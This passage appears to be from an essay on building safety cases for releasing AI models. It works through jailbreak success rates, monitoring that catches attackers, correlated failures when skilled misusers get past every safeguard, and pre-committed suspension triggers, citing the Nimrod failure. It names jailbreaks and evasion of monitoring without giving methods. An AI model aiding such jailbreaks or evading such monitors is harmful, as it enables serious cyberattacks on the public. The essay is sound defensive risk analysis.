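A safety case begins with a claim about a particular use of a system, such as "releasing this model to the public will cause at most a few additional serious cyberattacks a year". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Red teaming supports only some of these, so the developer needs other evidence for the rest.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use a model for serious attacks. The developer claims that 5 per cent of them will find a working jailbreak, that monitoring will stop 80 per cent of those people in time, and that 10 per cent of the remainder will get something that they could not have got elsewhere. The expected number of successful misusers is then

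1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1

The red team's results support the estimate that 5 per cent of attackers find a jailbreak. Trials in which testers try to avoid detection could support the 80 per cent figure, and comparisons with weaker models, like Anthropic's in June, could support the 10 per cent. If the red team was too optimistic and half of attackers find a jailbreak, the result rises from 1 to 10. The developer needs to know how far the estimate could be wrong, but does not need to prove that no phrasing works.

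Multiplying the figures is also risky, because the same people may get past every safeguard. If the 50 people who find a jailbreak are also skilled enough to avoid monitoring, the result is 5. If they all also know how to get help that no other model can give, the result is 50. A red team that tests each safeguard separately would miss this overlap, so at least some testers should attack the whole system and try to complete a realistic task.

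When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can recalculate the figures in the argument and see whether the main claim still holds. Amazon's technique might raise the 5 per cent, because it is evidence about how easily people can get past the classifiers. Anthropic's comparison is evidence that what they obtain is often available elsewhere, which might lower the 10 per cent. A universal jailbreak that unlocked advanced hacking would probably raise both figures.

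Safety cases have failed too. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer who wants to release a model could make the same mistake by choosing favourable figures and treating each clean red-team result as confirmation that the model is safe.

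One protection is to state before release which findings would defeat the case. A developer might commit to suspending a model if anyone finds a universal jailbreak in less than 50 hours, or if any jailbreak, however narrow, lets the model find software flaws that no other public model can find. If such a rule had been in place on 12 June, Anthropic and the government could have argued about whether Amazon's technique met the second condition, and run the comparison with weaker models to find out.
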